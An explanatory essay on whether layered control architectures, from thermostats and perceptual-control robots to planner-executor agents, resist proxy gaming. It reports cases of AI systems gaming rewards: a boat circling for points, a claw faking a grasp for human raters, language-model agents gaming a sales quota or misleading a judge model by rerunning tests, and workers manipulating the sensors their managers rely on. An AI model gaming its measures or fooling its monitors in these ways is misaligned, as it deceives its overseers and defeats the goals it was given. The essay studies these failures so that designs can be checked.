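# Hierarchical control architectures and whether layered goals resist proxy gaming

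## What layered goals and proxy gaming are, and what is claimed

A hierarchical control architecture divides an agent's decisions among levels. Each level below the top receives a goal from the level above, and only the lowest level acts on the world. Engineers build robots this way, some neuroscientists describe the brain this way, and many language-model agents have a planner that hands tasks to an executor. Most arguments for the design are about efficiency. There is also a safety argument that an agent with goals at several levels might be less likely than an agent with a single objective to maximize a number at the expense of what the number was meant to measure.

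### Rewards and what they stand for

Much of the evidence comes from reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns by trial and error. At each step the agent takes an action, then receives the environment's new state and a number called the *reward*. The agent's *policy* is its rule for choosing actions in each state. Its *return* is the total reward it collects in an episode, usually discounted, so that a reward arriving t steps from now is multiplied by γ^t, where γ is a number slightly below 1. Training searches for a policy with a high expected return.

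The designer's goal does not appear anywhere in that procedure. The designer wants a clean house or a won race, but has to write down something a program can count. A *proxy* is a measurable quantity that stands in for the goal. *Proxy gaming* means raising or satisfying the proxy in ways that do not serve the goal, or that harm it. Machine-learning papers mostly call this "reward hacking" or "specification gaming". Proxy gaming does not require intention, because a learning algorithm can game a proxy by drifting toward whatever scores well, without representing the goal at all.

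People also game proxies. *Dead rats, dopamine, performance metrics, and peacock tails* (John, Caldwell and colleagues, 2024) opens with an example from Hanoi in 1902, where French colonial officials who feared bubonic plague paid a bounty for dead rats. When the heaps of corpses became a nuisance, the officials paid one cent per tail instead. Residents delivered thousands of tails, but tailless rats began to appear around the city, and some people started breeding rats for the bounty. When the officials ended the scheme, the breeders released their now worthless rats and the rat population surged.

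The best-known case from a trained agent is a boat-racing video game, CoastRunners. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) retells it in a collection of 26 such cases. Researchers used the in-game score as the reward, assuming that a high score meant a good race. But the game also gives points for hitting targets along the course. The agent found a lagoon where it could circle and knock over three targets just as they reappeared, catching fire and hitting other boats as it went. It never finished the race but scored about 20 percent more than human players.

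The general pattern is called Goodhart's law, after the economist Charles Goodhart, and is popularly stated as "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." Goodhart's original, narrower remark was that a statistical regularity tends to collapse once someone uses it for control. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) separates four ways this can happen. Selecting for a high score also selects for lucky noise in the score. Pushing a score to extremes can move the system into conditions where the score and the goal were never related. Intervening on a score can break the causal link that made it informative. Another agent with its own goals can exploit the fact that someone is using the score. The last way is relevant here because one part of a layered agent sets a measure and another part learns to meet it.

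### When a proxy counts as hackable

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022) gave the idea a formal definition in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*. Write P(π) for the expected return of a policy π under the proxy, and T(π) for its expected return under the true reward. The proxy is *hackable* if there are two policies, π and π′, such that

P(π) < P(π′) while T(π) > T(π′).

Switching to a policy that scores higher on the proxy can lower the true return. Their illustration is a robot with three rooms to clean, all equally important to the owner. Suppose the proxy rewards cleaning the attic and the bedroom but not the kitchen. A choice of rooms that scores higher on this proxy is never worse for the owner, so the proxy is safe. Now suppose the proxy rewards cleaning only the attic. Cleaning just the attic scores 1 on this proxy, while cleaning the bedroom and the kitchen scores 0. The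 true rewards are 1 and 2, so this proxy is hackable.

The definition is very demanding. Skalse and colleagues prove that, over all randomized policies, a proxy meets it only if it ranks policies exactly as the true reward does or if one of the two rewards rates all policies equally. *Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) therefore proposes a threshold that ordinary proxies can meet. The proxy must correlate with the true reward under a base policy, such as typical human driving. Hacking has occurred when a policy optimized for the proxy earns less true reward than the base policy. In the paper's traffic simulator, the true reward is short commutes for everyone and the proxy is average speed. Self-driving cars trained on the proxy block the on-ramps, which speeds up the highway but strands everyone waiting to join it.

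To judge a design, you can use the definition from Skalse and colleagues to check whether gaming is possible, and the one from Laidlaw and colleagues to check whether it has happened badly enough to matter. Gaming does not always happen. In *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, Karwowski, Bai and colleagues (2023) optimized imperfect proxies in many small artificial environments. In 19.3% of the experiments, the true return fell from an earlier peak as optimization pressure increased. A single layered agent that behaves well is therefore weak evidence that layering prevents gaming, because a flat agent might have behaved well too.

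### One task, two agents

A *flat learner* has one policy trained on one objective, with no internal levels that set goals. In a *layered agent*, higher levels set goals for lower levels and the lowest level acts. A small task from *Discovering Temporal Structure*, a survey of hierarchical reinforcement learning (Klissarov, Bagaria and colleagues, 2025), illustrates the difference. An agent starts in one of two rooms connected only by a doorway, and its goal is to reach a square in the other room. Suppose that reaching the square gives a reward of 1 and ends the episode.

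The flat learner picks one move at a time and gets no feedback until it happens to reach the goal. The layered agent has a *manager*, which picks a *subgoal* such as "be in the doorway", and a *worker*, which picks the moves. When the worker reaches the doorway, it receives a *pseudo-reward*, a reward that exists only inside the agent. The manager then picks the next subgoal, which is the goal square.

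| | Flat learner | Manager | Worker |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it chooses | Every move | The next subgoal | Every move toward the subgoal |
| Who sets its goal | The designer | The designer | The manager |
| What earns it reward | Reaching the goal square | Reaching the goal square | Reaching the subgoal |

Rewards are often divided this way. In *Convergence and stability of Q-learning in Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning* (2025), the high level's action is the low level's goal, and the high level's reward derives from the reward of the original task. *Towards better dense rewards in Reinforcement Learning Applications* (2025) describes a high level that learns from the environment's reward and a low level that learns from its distance to the subgoal. That high level also receives a bonus, itself another proxy, for proposing subgoals that are not too hard to reach.

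The rows of that table matter more than the boxes in an architecture diagram. Klissarov and colleagues argue that the learning algorithm makes an agent hierarchical, whatever its architecture, and that a single neural network can contain both levels. When assessing a new design, it helps to know who sets each goal and what each level is rewarded for.

Suppose the first room also contains a coin that pays 0.1 and reappears every five steps, and γ is 0.99. An agent that stays with the coin forever collects a return of 0.1/(1 − 0.99⁵), or about 2, while the goal square pays at most 1. A flat learner that optimizes well will therefore stay with the coin. Whether the layered agent does too depends on its design. If the designer allows only the doorway and the goal square as subgoals, and the worker earns nothing for coins, the agent walks past the coin. If the manager can choose any square as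 a subgoal, it has an incentive to keep choosing the coin's square, because its reward comes from the same source as the flat learner's.

### Four claims that sound alike

One reason to expect layers to help comes from Dharna and colleagues' explanation of the boat example, which contrasts the algorithm with human players "who can keep a hierarchy of goals in mind" and so know that the points are secondary to the race. The survey by Klissarov and colleagues does not include resistance to proxy gaming among the benefits of hierarchy. It lists better exploration, easier credit assignment (working out which decisions led to a result), transfer of skills to new tasks, planning and interpretability. Interpretability comes closest, since a person can follow "reach the stairs" more easily than a stream of joint forces and can step in, though in that case the person does the correcting.

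"Layered goals resist gaming" can mean at least four things, and evidence for one is often no evidence for the others.

**The first claim is that higher levels notice and correct gaming by lower levels.** Sahoo and Junkin (2025) come close to asserting this in *The Horcrux*. They present an architecture with Planner, Coordinator and Executor modules that they say detects and mitigates reward hacking, and they report 34% less of it when the system splits tasks into 12 to 25 steps. Their data were 1,000 samples from a set of human preferences between chatbot replies, although the paper's subtitle refers to embodied agents. The 34% result is about how finely to split a task, so it doesn't show that a higher level caught any gaming.

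A better test would let a worker find some way to collect its pseudo-reward without doing the job. The claim gains support if the manager then changes the subgoal or withholds the pseudo-reward without a human patching the system. It loses support if the manager keeps measuring success. Dharna and colleagues describe a robot claw, trained on human judgments of video clips, that learned to hover between the camera and an object so that it seemed to be holding the object. A manager watching through that camera would have been no better able to detect this than the people were. Layered control can also fail if the worker's gaming raises the manager's own reward, because the manager then has no incentive to correct it.

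**Claim 2 is that holding a target creates less pressure to game than maximizing does.** A thermostat set to 20 degrees stops heating once the room reaches that temperature. An agent that holds each quantity at a *set point*, a fixed or slowly changing target value, might likewise stop before pursuing the proxy starts to harm the goal. Experiments by Karwowski and colleagues make this somewhat plausible, because in the runs where the true return eventually fell, it first rose with the proxy. A test could give two copies of an agent the same proxy, with one holding it at a value and the other pushing it as high as possible. The result would support the claim if the copy holding the value kept more of the true return as both became more capable.

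An agent that games its way to a target and then stops would be evidence against the claim. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner, 2026) tested language models in eight settings where an unintended action would score well. In one, a sales agent has a quota to meet on the last day of the quarter, and its valid sales fall short. The agent gains nothing by exceeding the quota, yet this was among the three settings where models gamed most often. The study tested single models, so it doesn't show how layered systems behave, but it does suggest that a target reduces the pressure to game only if the agent can reach it honestly.

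**Claim 3: intermediate goals keep an agent out of reward traps.** A *reward trap* is a source of easy, repeatable reward that keeps an agent from the intended goal, like the lagoon or the coin. If the subgoal lies beyond the trap and the worker gets no reward inside it, the agent may never settle there. Evidence for this claim would have to show a layered agent getting past a trap where a flat learner stays stuck, even when the flat learner receives the same intermediate rewards. If only the layered agent receives them, the designer's hints may explain its success.

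Intermediate rewards can themselves be gamed. Dharna and colleagues describe agents in the strategy game StarCraft II that earned reward for damaging enemies, and learned to let the enemies' shields recover so that they could damage them again. *Lean4AgenticRL* (2026) describes a similar risk for language-model agents. If part of the reward depends on a judge model seeing repeated attempts to fix and retry, an agent can mislead the judge by running the same test command several times. If workers in layered agents game their pseudo-rewards in this way, the layers have moved the problem down a level. John and colleagues point out that a nested system can regulate itself through a cascade of proxies, one per level, and the proxy can diverge from the goal at each level.

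**Claim 4: layering repairs a badly chosen top-level goal.** The *top-level goal* is the objective of the highest level, which no other level inside the agent sets or corrects. This is the strongest claim and has the least support. In the two-room task with the coin, if the manager can choose any subgoal, the designer's mistake leads the agent to make repeated, well-executed trips to the coin. The claim would gain support if layered agents with a flawed top-level reward reliably earned more true return than flat learners with the same reward, and nothing else in the design carried information about the true goal. Evidence that competent workers serve the flawed reward more efficiently would count against it.

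*Hierarchical Reward Design from Language* (2026) used a language model to turn written instructions into rewards, either flat or hierarchical. In a kitchen task, agents with hierarchical rewards matched an instruction about chopping 92.86% of the time, against 10.00% for agents with flat ones. The flat format could express the instruction in principle, but the code was intricate, and only one candidate reward expressed it correctly. This is a good reason to write goals in layers, because layers can help someone state the goal correctly, but it doesn't show that they can rescue an agent whose goal is wrong.

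### The order of the checks

The first thing to check in a particular design is what each level senses. If a manager's readings are the same whether the job is done or faked, the design fails claim 1 regardless of its other features. The second check is whether each level holds a target or maximizes, which determines whether claim 2 applies. The third is how the lower levels are rewarded and how the levels train together, which determine whether claim 3 holds. The fourth is whether anything corrects the highest goal, because claim 4 has no mechanism if nothing does. The last is a direct comparison with a flat agent, such as an experiment on the Atari game Kangaroo. All five checks can be tried on the brain and on the planner and executor systems now running in robots and language models.

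## Checking what each level senses

A manager can correct a faked job only if the faking changes something the manager senses. The simplest system for working out when that happens is a control loop, which has little more than a sensor, a target and an action. Engineers and psychologists have stacked such loops into hierarchies for half a century, and some of those hierarchies control robots.

### A single loop

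A heater whose power depends on a thermometer forms a control loop. The loop's *reference signal* is the target for the thermometer's reading, say 20 degrees. A *comparator* subtracts the reading from the reference signal to get the *error*. The loop multiplies the error by its *gain*, which sets how strongly it reacts, to get its *output*, in this case heat. Anything else that changes the temperature is a *disturbance*. If someone opens a window, the room cools, the error grows and the heater puts out more heat. The loop contains no information about windows and doesn't need any, because the window's effect shows up in the reading.

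Engineers worked out the mathematics of negative feedback in the 1930s and 1940s. The mathematician Norbert Wiener then made it a foundation of cybernetics, the study of control and communication in animals and machines, and the psychiatrist W. Ross Ashby used it to explain how a brain could keep an animal's vital quantities within safe limits. From the 1950s onward, the medical physicist William Powers built on this work to develop *perceptual control theory*, which holds that people and animals vary their actions to keep their perceptions at preferred values. He presented the theory at length in his 1973 book, *Behavior: The Control of Perception*.

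In *A perception-based approach to robotics and artificial life* (2018), the roboticist Rupert Young points out that a driver turns the wheel until the car appears between the white lines, not to a particular angle. The driver therefore cancels the combined effect of wind, tyre pressure and road surface without measuring any of them.

Unlike perceptual control theory, most control engineering tends to regulate a system's outputs in a single loop, and hierarchies are much less common, according to *PCT and Beyond* (2016). In *Implementation of a Perceptual Controller for an Inverted Pendulum Robot*, Johnson, Zhou and colleagues (2020) stress another difference, which is that engineers usually expect a user to supply the reference signal from outside, as with a thermostat, whereas Powers put it inside the system. For judging a layered design, the most useful part of the theory is its claim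 that a loop controls its own sensor reading. A thermostat therefore controls a room's temperature only as far as its reading tracks that temperature.

### Disturbances and sensor errors

A little algebra shows how much this matters. Write r for the reference signal, p for the reading, G for the gain and d for whatever the disturbance adds to the temperature. Count temperature so that the room would sit at 0 with no heating and no disturbance. The output is G(r − p), the temperature is the output plus the disturbance, and for now the thermometer is accurate. So

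p = G(r − p) + d.

Moving the terms in p to one side gives p(1 + G) = G·r + d, and the reading settles at

p = (G·r + d)/(1 + G).

With r = 20, G = 100 and an open window that takes away 10 degrees (d = −10), the reading settles at 1990/101, or about 19.7. With the window shut, it would settle at about 19.8, so the loop reduces the window's effect from 10 degrees to about a tenth of a degree.

If the window is now shut but the thermometer reads 5 degrees too high, the reading is the output plus 5, and the same algebra gives (2000 + 5)/101, or about 19.85. The reading is close to the target, but the room is 5 degrees colder, at 14.85. Every signal inside the loop is close to what it would be in a warm room.

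In general, a disturbance reaches the room multiplied by 1/(1 + G), while a sensor error reaches it multiplied by G/(1 + G), with the sign reversed. Those two fractions always add up to 1. A designer who raises the gain to suppress disturbances therefore makes the room follow the sensor's error more closely. At a gain of 1, a thermometer that reads 5 too high makes the room 2.5 degrees colder than it would otherwise be. At a gain of 100 the loss is 4.95 degrees. (Low gain is no remedy, since a loop with a gain of 1 and an accurate thermometer only gets the room to 10 degrees.)

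A controller can resist disturbances without resisting gaming. When an open window cools a room, the thermometer reading falls with the room's temperature, so a thermostat can correct for it. Proxy gaming makes the reading diverge from the actual temperature, so in this model it is a sensor error. The control loop that best corrects for the open window is also the one most misled by a warm hand on the thermometer. Showing that a controller withstands pushes and gusts is therefore no evidence that it resists gaming.

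### Adding a level

In Powers's hierarchy, the output of a higher loop is the reference signal of the loop below. In Johnson and colleagues' example of sipping cold water, the higher loop senses temperature at the lips and holds it at "cold" by changing the reference signals for the wrist. Still lower loops manage the joint and the muscles. Only the lowest loops act on the world, so this is a layered agent in the sense used here.

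Higher loops also run more slowly. If an upper loop reacted as fast as the one beneath it, it would keep correcting errors that the lower loop was already removing, and the pair could oscillate. Albus (1991), in *Outline for a Theory of Intelligence*, proposes that control bandwidth, roughly how fast a level can respond, should fall about tenfold with each step up.

Suppose the room with the bad thermometer gets a second, accurate thermometer on the far wall, and an upper loop that reads it. The upper loop has its own reference signal of 20, and once a minute it adds half of its error to the lower loop's reference signal. Its first reading is 14.85, so it raises the lower reference signal from 20 to 22.57, which brings the room to 17.40. A minute later it raises the reference signal to 23.87, and the room reaches 18.69. Eventually the lower reference signal settles at about 25.2, with the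 faulty thermometer reading 25 and the room at 20. The upper loop corrects the room temperature without having to diagnose the fault.

An upper loop that reads only the faulty thermometer does much less. It starts with a reading of 19.85, which is 0.15 below the target, and raises the lower loop's reference signal to 20.15. The reading is then exactly 20, but the room is at 15, so the extra level has only reduced the room's error from 5.15 degrees to 5.

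| Arrangement | Lower reference signal | Lower reading | Room |
|---|---|---|---|
| One loop, accurate thermometer, window open | 20 | 19.70 | 19.70 |
| One loop, thermometer reads 5 too high | 20 | 19.85 | 14.85 |
| Upper loop added, with its own accurate thermometer | 25.20 | 25 | 20 |
| Upper loop added, reading only the faulty thermometer | 20.15 | 20 | 15 |
| Upper thermometer reads 5 too high, lower one accurate | 15.15 | 15 | 15 |

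The last row shows that it matters which level has the good sensor. The upper loop keeps adjusting the lower loop's reference signal until its own reading matches its target, so the upper sensor determines the outcome, not an average of the two. A bad sensor at the top therefore spoils a lower loop that was working.

Independence can also be partial. If the upper loop reads the average of four thermometers and one of them reads 5 degrees too high, the average is 1.25 degrees too high and the room ends up at 18.75. This case is closer to the textbook hierarchy than the one with a separate thermometer, because Powers built higher perceptions out of lower ones. Joint angles, for example, combine into a perception of where the hand is, so an error in a joint angle carries into the perceived hand position. A designer who follows Powers's design therefore has to add a separate sensor to get an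 independent check.

### What this means for claim 1

The two-thermometer room shows that even with very simple parts, a higher level can correct a lower one, as claim 1 requires. It also shows that the number of levels does not matter if they all depend on the same reading.

A separate sensor may still not be enough. In the example, the fault was constant, so setting the lower reference signal to 25 degrees produced 20. Suppose instead that the lower loop's output drives a heat lamp aimed at its own thermometer. The lower reading then matches any reference signal the loop receives, while the room stays cold. The upper loop detects a large error that never shrinks, but it can only respond by continuing to raise the lower reference signal, which makes the lamp hotter and the problem worse.

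A worker that learns may well behave more like the heat lamp than the miscalibrated thermometer, since training reinforces whatever moves the reading most easily. Such a design needs another response to persistent error, such as switching the worker off, withholding its pseudo-reward or alerting a person.

Very large reference signals are dangerous even when every sensor works. In an exchange in Closed Loop, a periodical on perceptual control, Powers remarks that in an emergency the spinal cord can receive reference signals so large that tendons and muscles rip loose. Robot builders limit reference signals for a similar reason. A limit also helps against gaming, because a reference signal stuck at its maximum is easy to monitor.

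A higher level can also be too slow to correct a lower one. If each level is ten times slower than the one below and the lowest loop corrects errors in a hundredth of a second, the fourth level takes about ten seconds. If a lower level falsifies its reading for only one second, the fourth level can't correct it in time, even with a perfect sensor.

To find out what an animal controls, perceptual control theorists gently disturb some quantity and watch whether the animal's actions cancel the disturbance. A reviewer can test a layered design the same way, using two interventions. The first changes the real condition and leaves the sensors alone, as with the open window. The second changes one level's reading and leaves the real condition alone, for instance by warming the lower thermometer. If the room cools after the second intervention and stays cool, no higher level has an independent reading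 of the room.

### Robots that control what they sense

Matić, Valerjev and Gomez-Marin (2021), in *Hierarchical Control of Visually-Guided Movements in a 3D-Printed Robot Arm*, describe the closest match to the two-thermometer room. Their arm has four joints and moves a pen over a graphics tablet. The lower level calculates the hand's position from joint sensors and the stored lengths of the arm's segments. The researchers kept the lower level's gain low because the sensors are noisy, the plastic flexes and the gears have slack. The upper level uses a webcam to locate a green marker on the tip of the hand, and the tablet to measure the pen's pressure and tilt. Its outputs are the lower level's reference signals. The lower level updates 200 times a second with a delay of 5 to 10 milliseconds, and the upper level updates about 30 times a second with a delay of 180 to 190 milliseconds.

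In one test, the researchers attached a 12-centimetre piece of plastic to the hand and moved the marker to its far end. The lower level's stored lengths no longer matched the marker's position, but the arm still brought the marker to its targets without learning or reprogramming. In another test, they tilted the tablet by 30 degrees, and the upper level kept the pen's pressure and angle near their reference values by changing the height and angle of the hand. The paper says that precise pressure control made up for the imprecise joint sensors below it, which is the correction described by the algebra, here on a physical arm.

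The researchers also rotated the camera by 30 degrees, which was near the limit of what the arm could handle. The arm made larger errors but still brought the marker to the target in the camera's picture, which is also where they measured the error. On the tabletop, a target 10 centimetres from the centre of the picture now corresponded to a spot about 5 centimetres from the old one. If the goal had been to reach the original spot, the arm would have missed it while the camera indicated success, and no sensor above the camera could have corrected the error. The experiment is good evidence of robustness and also reproduces the case in the last row of the table.

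The arm also couldn't keep up with fast targets. When the target went round an ellipse about 0.8 times a second, the arm drew a smaller ellipse. In a model the researchers fitted to the arm, the ellipse shrank to about a third of its proper size. Their filters made the upper loop stable despite its delay, but also blocked fast changes.

A balancing robot shows what happens without the second sensor. Johnson, Young and colleagues put a four-level perceptual controller on a two-wheeled Lego robot. They compared it with a simple proportional controller and a linear quadratic regulator, a standard method that uses a model of the system to trade error against effort. The robot stood with an error of about 2 degrees under perceptual control and swung by about 5 degrees under the other two. With the perceptual controller, it also stayed within 5 millimetres of its assigned position and recovered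 from pushes that displaced it by more than 15 centimetres, though the last recovery took over 25 seconds.

I would not put much weight on the size of that advantage. The researchers tuned the controllers by hand, and they mention that a better-tuned regulator in another study kept a similar robot to about 3 degrees.

The robot estimated its position from the rotation of its wheels, while the researchers tracked it separately with twelve cameras around the test area. After moving to points 20 and 40 centimetres away, the robot failed to settle back at its starting point. The researchers thought wheel slip was the likely cause. A slipping wheel turns without carrying the robot the full distance, so the wheel reading can match the target while the robot is in the wrong place. The cameras recorded this drift, but they were not part of the controller. An upper level that received their data could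 have moved the robot back.

The same paper gives a small example of an unnecessary level causing a fault. Powers's original controller for this problem had five levels, and it could come to rest at the origin even when its target was somewhere else. Removing one level fixed this.

*Achieving natural behavior in a robot using neurally inspired hierarchical perceptual control* (Barter and Yin, 2021) describes a four-legged robot with twelve joints and four levels of control. The lowest level controls the torque at each joint, and the next controls how fast each joint turns. The third controls the position of the feet and the position and tilt of the trunk. The fourth controls the direction and distance to a target, which the experimenter supplies. The hierarchy updates about 230 times a second, though the top level changes the reference signals below it only gradually. The joints can also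 have a torque limit, beyond which they yield instead of breaking.

The robot fell in 7 of 48 sessions walking over loose rocks and in 3 of 25 over piled rocks. It had no training and no model of the terrain, although the researchers tuned its gains by hand. When they switched off the control of forward tilt while the robot stepped in place, the trunk drifted, and it recovered when they switched the control back on, so that loop was correcting the trunk's tilt. The researchers did not compare the robot with another controller, and have put off doing so until it has stronger motors.

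The robot cannot see, and its fourth level has no sensor of its own for the outside world. That level estimates position by adding up the movements of the legs that are on the ground, much as the balancing robot counted wheel turns. If a foot slides on a loose rock, the estimate can be wrong, and the top level has nothing to check it against. The distances to target that Barter and Yin report also come from the robot's internal signals, in sessions without falls. Photographs show the robot near its targets, so there is no reason to think its position estimates were badly wrong. Confirming that it reached a target would still require an independent measurement, such as one made with a tape measure.

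Young has built simpler demonstrations from Lego. *2017HackadayPrize Final Video* describes a leg with two motorised joints, a balance sensor and an ultrasonic range sensor, plus a third joint that a person moves by hand to unbalance it. The lower loop keeps the leg balanced, and an upper loop changes the balance loop's reference signal to keep the leg a set distance from an object. The upper loop has its own source of information, the range sensor. Moving the third joint by hand tests the leg's balance, but doesn't show what the leg would do if one of the sensors were wrong.

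### A game player that never reads the score

One of these controllers plays video games, which makes it easier to compare with agents that learn from reward. *High Performance Across Two Atari Paddle Games* (Gulrez and Mansell, 2021) uses the same four-level controller for Breakout, where the player knocks out bricks by bouncing a ball off a paddle, and for the table-tennis game Pong. The top level senses the distance between paddle and ball and tries to keep it at zero. The levels below control the paddle's direction, its position and the button presses. The controller does no learning, and all its gains are set to 1.

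The system's best Breakout score over 500 games was 862. The paper lists 401 for DQN, an early deep reinforcement learning agent, after 10 million frames of training, and 864 for the human record. In Pong, the system scored 18 with a setting that skips frames and 21 without it, while most of the trained agents scored 21. These are best scores, and the paper puts the system's "average highest score" in Breakout at a little over 400. The researchers also did much of what a learning agent has to do for itself. They wrote code to find the ball and the paddle, and worked out that the system should control the distance between them.

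The controller never receives the score, so it cannot pursue points the way the racing boat in CoastRunners did. This advantage comes from the choice of what to sense. But the distance to the ball is also a proxy. The controller does not sense bricks, so hitting every ball with the paddle fully satisfies its top level, even if the ball never reaches the last brick. Play sometimes got stuck, usually when only one or two bricks were left, and most of the time this made the agent lose a life.

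None of these robot or game experiments tested proxy gaming. The researchers pushed, tilted, blocked and rotated things, and the controllers mostly kept their readings near the reference signals. The controllers also didn't learn during the tests, so they couldn't have discovered an easier way to change a reading.

Perceptual control theory does have a learning process, called *reorganisation*, which makes random changes and keeps the ones that help. Gulrez and Mansell say it can change both the gains and the functions that turn raw input into perceptions. A system that can change its input functions might reduce its error by changing what it perceives, for example by drifting toward a function whose value always matches the reference signal. The gaming experiment I would most like to see on one of these robots would test whether reorganisation does this in practice.

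### Subsumption and the Real-time Control System

Two other traditions in robotics also use layers, and they give different answers to the question of what each level senses.

Rodney Brooks published the *subsumption architecture* in 1986. According to Murdock's (1997) summary, Brooks's paper shows that a layered hierarchy of agents at increasing levels of abstraction can control a robot effectively. Each layer is a complete path from sensors to action. A bottom layer might avoid obstacles, and a layer above it might make the robot wander or explore. A higher layer takes over by replacing a lower layer's inputs or blocking its outputs.

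A subsumption controller is not a layered agent in the sense used here, because its higher layers do not set goals for the lower ones and more than one layer can drive the motors. Its layers' direct access to sensors is an advantage, since a fault in one layer's sensor need not affect the others. But no layer checks another layer's output against a requested result, so the correction in the two-thermometer room cannot happen. Subsumption also proved hard to extend, because upper layers interfered with the internal workings of lower ones and a small change near the bottom could force engineers to redesign the whole controller.

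James Albus's Real-time Control System dates from the 1970s and is much closer to Powers. *The Construction of Reality in an AI* (2023), a review, compares the two as hierarchies of feedback loops. The main difference is that Albus's levels plan. Each module processes sensory input, maintains a predictive memory and breaks its goal into simpler commands for the level below. Albus expects the scope of goals and the planning horizon to each grow about tenfold with each level up.

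*Hierarchical control of intelligent machines applied to space station telerobots* describes a version for space station robots that separates the parts into three parallel hierarchies. One breaks down tasks, one processes sensory data and one holds the world model. The sensory hierarchy updates the world model as fast as it can, and the task modules often get their information from that model.

A world model can combine readings from several sensors and fill in for one that is temporarily blocked, but it can also become a single point of failure. If a faulty sensor records in the model that a loose bolt is tight, every level that consults that entry will treat the bolt as tight, even though an architecture diagram would still show separate sensing at each level. You can check a design of this kind by tracing each level's information back to the instrument it came from and counting the instruments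 rather than the boxes in the diagram.

### Is feedback only as good as its measurement?

One objection is that a control loop cannot be better than its measurement, and that a hierarchy only moves the weak point to the top. The algebra supports this objection because, when the upper loop is steady, the room temperature is off by exactly the upper thermometer's error.

Barter and Yin argue that reinforcement learning systems are not truly autonomous because the designer defines the reward from an observer's point of view, whereas their robot compares its own perceptions with its own internal reference signals at every level. Even if they are right about autonomy, making the comparison internally does not prevent gaming, because the comparison in the cold room is also internal and the room is still cold.

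A hierarchy changes which measurement has to be accurate. In the two-thermometer room, the upper loop had fully corrected for the lower sensor's error once it settled. The lower sensor only had to be fast and move in roughly the right direction. The upper one had to be accurate but could be slow, which leaves room for a more expensive measurement, such as a person visiting once a day with a calibrated thermometer. Matić and colleagues' arm works on this principle, with cheap, fast joint sensors at the bottom and a slower camera on top. A flat controller with one sensor needs that sensor to be both fast and accurate.

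I find this reply convincing where someone can measure the real goal accurately, even if not often, and where the lower level isn't manipulating its own sensor. The position of a marker on a table and the temperature of a room can be measured accurately, but many of the goals people would like to put at the top of a hierarchy can't. Young notes that higher-level perceptions correspond less directly to physical properties, and that a self-driving car would need to perceive other drivers' intentions. No calibrated instrument measures intentions or customer satisfaction, so the outcome depends on the sensor whose quantity is hardest to measure.

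## Choosing targets or maxima

Thermostats have set points but don't learn, so a fair test of claim 2 needs an agent that has set points and learns just as well as any reward maximizer, and there is one in computational neuroscience.

### Reward as a fall in drive

*Homeostasis* is the process by which living things keep quantities such as body temperature and blood sugar within narrow limits. Keramati and Gutkin (2014), in *Homeostatic reinforcement learning for integrating reward collection and physiological stability*, explain how an animal could learn to do this by trial and error. They start from the *drive*, the distance between the animal's internal state and its set points. If h₁, h₂ and so on are the internal quantities and h₁*, h₂* and so on are their set points, the drive is

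D = (|h₁* − h₁|ⁿ + |h₂* − h₂|ⁿ + …)^(1/m),

where n and m control how steeply drive grows. With both equal to 2, this is ordinary straight-line distance, so an animal that is 3 units short of food and 4 units short of water has a drive of 5. The reward at each step is the fall in drive:

r = D(before) − D(after).

If the animal eats 3 units of food, its drive falls from 5 to 4 and its reward is 1. If it weren't thirsty, the reward for the same meal would be 3. Eating more wouldn't help even then, because a meal of 5 units would overshoot the set point by 2 and reduce the reward to 1, and a meal of 7 units would reduce it to −1.

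Keramati and Gutkin prove that an agent maximizing this reward also minimizes its total discounted deviation from the set points. One way to see why is to split the reward in two:

D(before) − D(after) = [D(before) − γ·D(after)] − (1 − γ)·D(after).

When you discount these rewards and add them up, the bracketed parts cancel from one step to the next and leave only the starting drive, D₀. So

return = D₀ − (1 − γ) × (discounted sum of later drives).

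The agent can't change D₀, so the only way to raise its return is to lower the sum of later drives.

The result holds only if the discount factor γ is below 1. At γ = 1 the last term disappears, and a path that nearly starves the animal earns as much as a direct path to the same end point. The proof also compares only paths that end at the set point, because any drive left over at the end would add another term. Finally, the agent must estimate the effects of its actions without bias, which is the weak point.

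This result does not weaken the optimizer. A set point gives the agent's objective a maximum instead of letting it rise forever, but any reinforcement learning algorithm can use the new reward, and the agent can plan as far ahead as before. In one of Keramati and Gutkin's simulations, an agent learns to start warming itself when a cue signals an injection of alcohol, which lowers body temperature. *Linking Homeostasis to Reinforcement Learning* (Yoshida, Sprekeler and Gutkin, 2025) gives fever as an example of a longer detour, in which a body moves away from its temperature set point to fight an infection and so reduces its total deviation over time. A capable agent with set points could likewise take a long route that its designer never expected and would not accept.

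### When going in circles pays

If an agent at its set point makes itself hungry by one unit and then eats, it loses 1 at the first step and gains 1 at the next, which discounting reduces to γ. The cycle earns −1 + γ, or −0.01 if γ is 0.99, so repeating it adds to the loss. An agent that receives +1 for every meal, hungry or not, can eat at every step and collect 1/(1 − γ), or 100 with the same γ. Without discounting, its total has no limit.

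The homeostatic reward prevents cycling and, separately, gives the agent a point at which to stop. Cycling fails because the agent loses exactly as much reward by leaving the set point as it gains by returning. The StarCraft II agents, by contrast, lost nothing when the enemies' shields refilled. A designer could have prevented this without a set point by rewarding the net change in the shields. But rewarding net change alone gives an agent no point at which to stop. An agent rewarded for each change in its bank balance gains nothing by withdrawing and redepositing money, but it always has a reason to get more unless the reward includes a set point.

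Even then, the agent may not stay at rest. *Continuous Homeostatic Reinforcement Learning for Self-Regulated Autonomous Agents* (Laurencon, Ségerie and colleagues, 2021) points out that in the 2014 model the internal state changes only when the agent acts, so the agent has to reach its set point only once. In the 2021 model the state drifts, as it does in a body that burns food, so the agent has to keep acting. This matters for safety because an agent whose needs return every day has a lasting interest in its food supply, even though each day's need is small.

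### Gaming the internal reading

The equivalence result is about the drive the agent computes, which it can only do from a reading. Keramati and Gutkin suggest that animals estimate a food's effect from its taste, since digestion takes too long to guide learning. Saccharin tastes sweet but has no calories, so an animal that relies on taste overestimates how much it will reduce hunger.

In their equations this breaks the protection against cycling, because the reward depends on the estimated effect while the internal state changes only by the true effect. Suppose an agent is 3 units short of food and its drive equals that gap. A sip of saccharin that tastes like one unit of food earns a reward of 3 − 2 = 1. The agent is still 3 units short, so the next sip also earns 1. Unless the agent learns to correct its estimate, it can keep collecting reward, just like the agent that receives +1 per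 meal. The cancellation works only if the "after" value at one step is the "before" value at the next, which a reviewer can check in the code that computes the reward.

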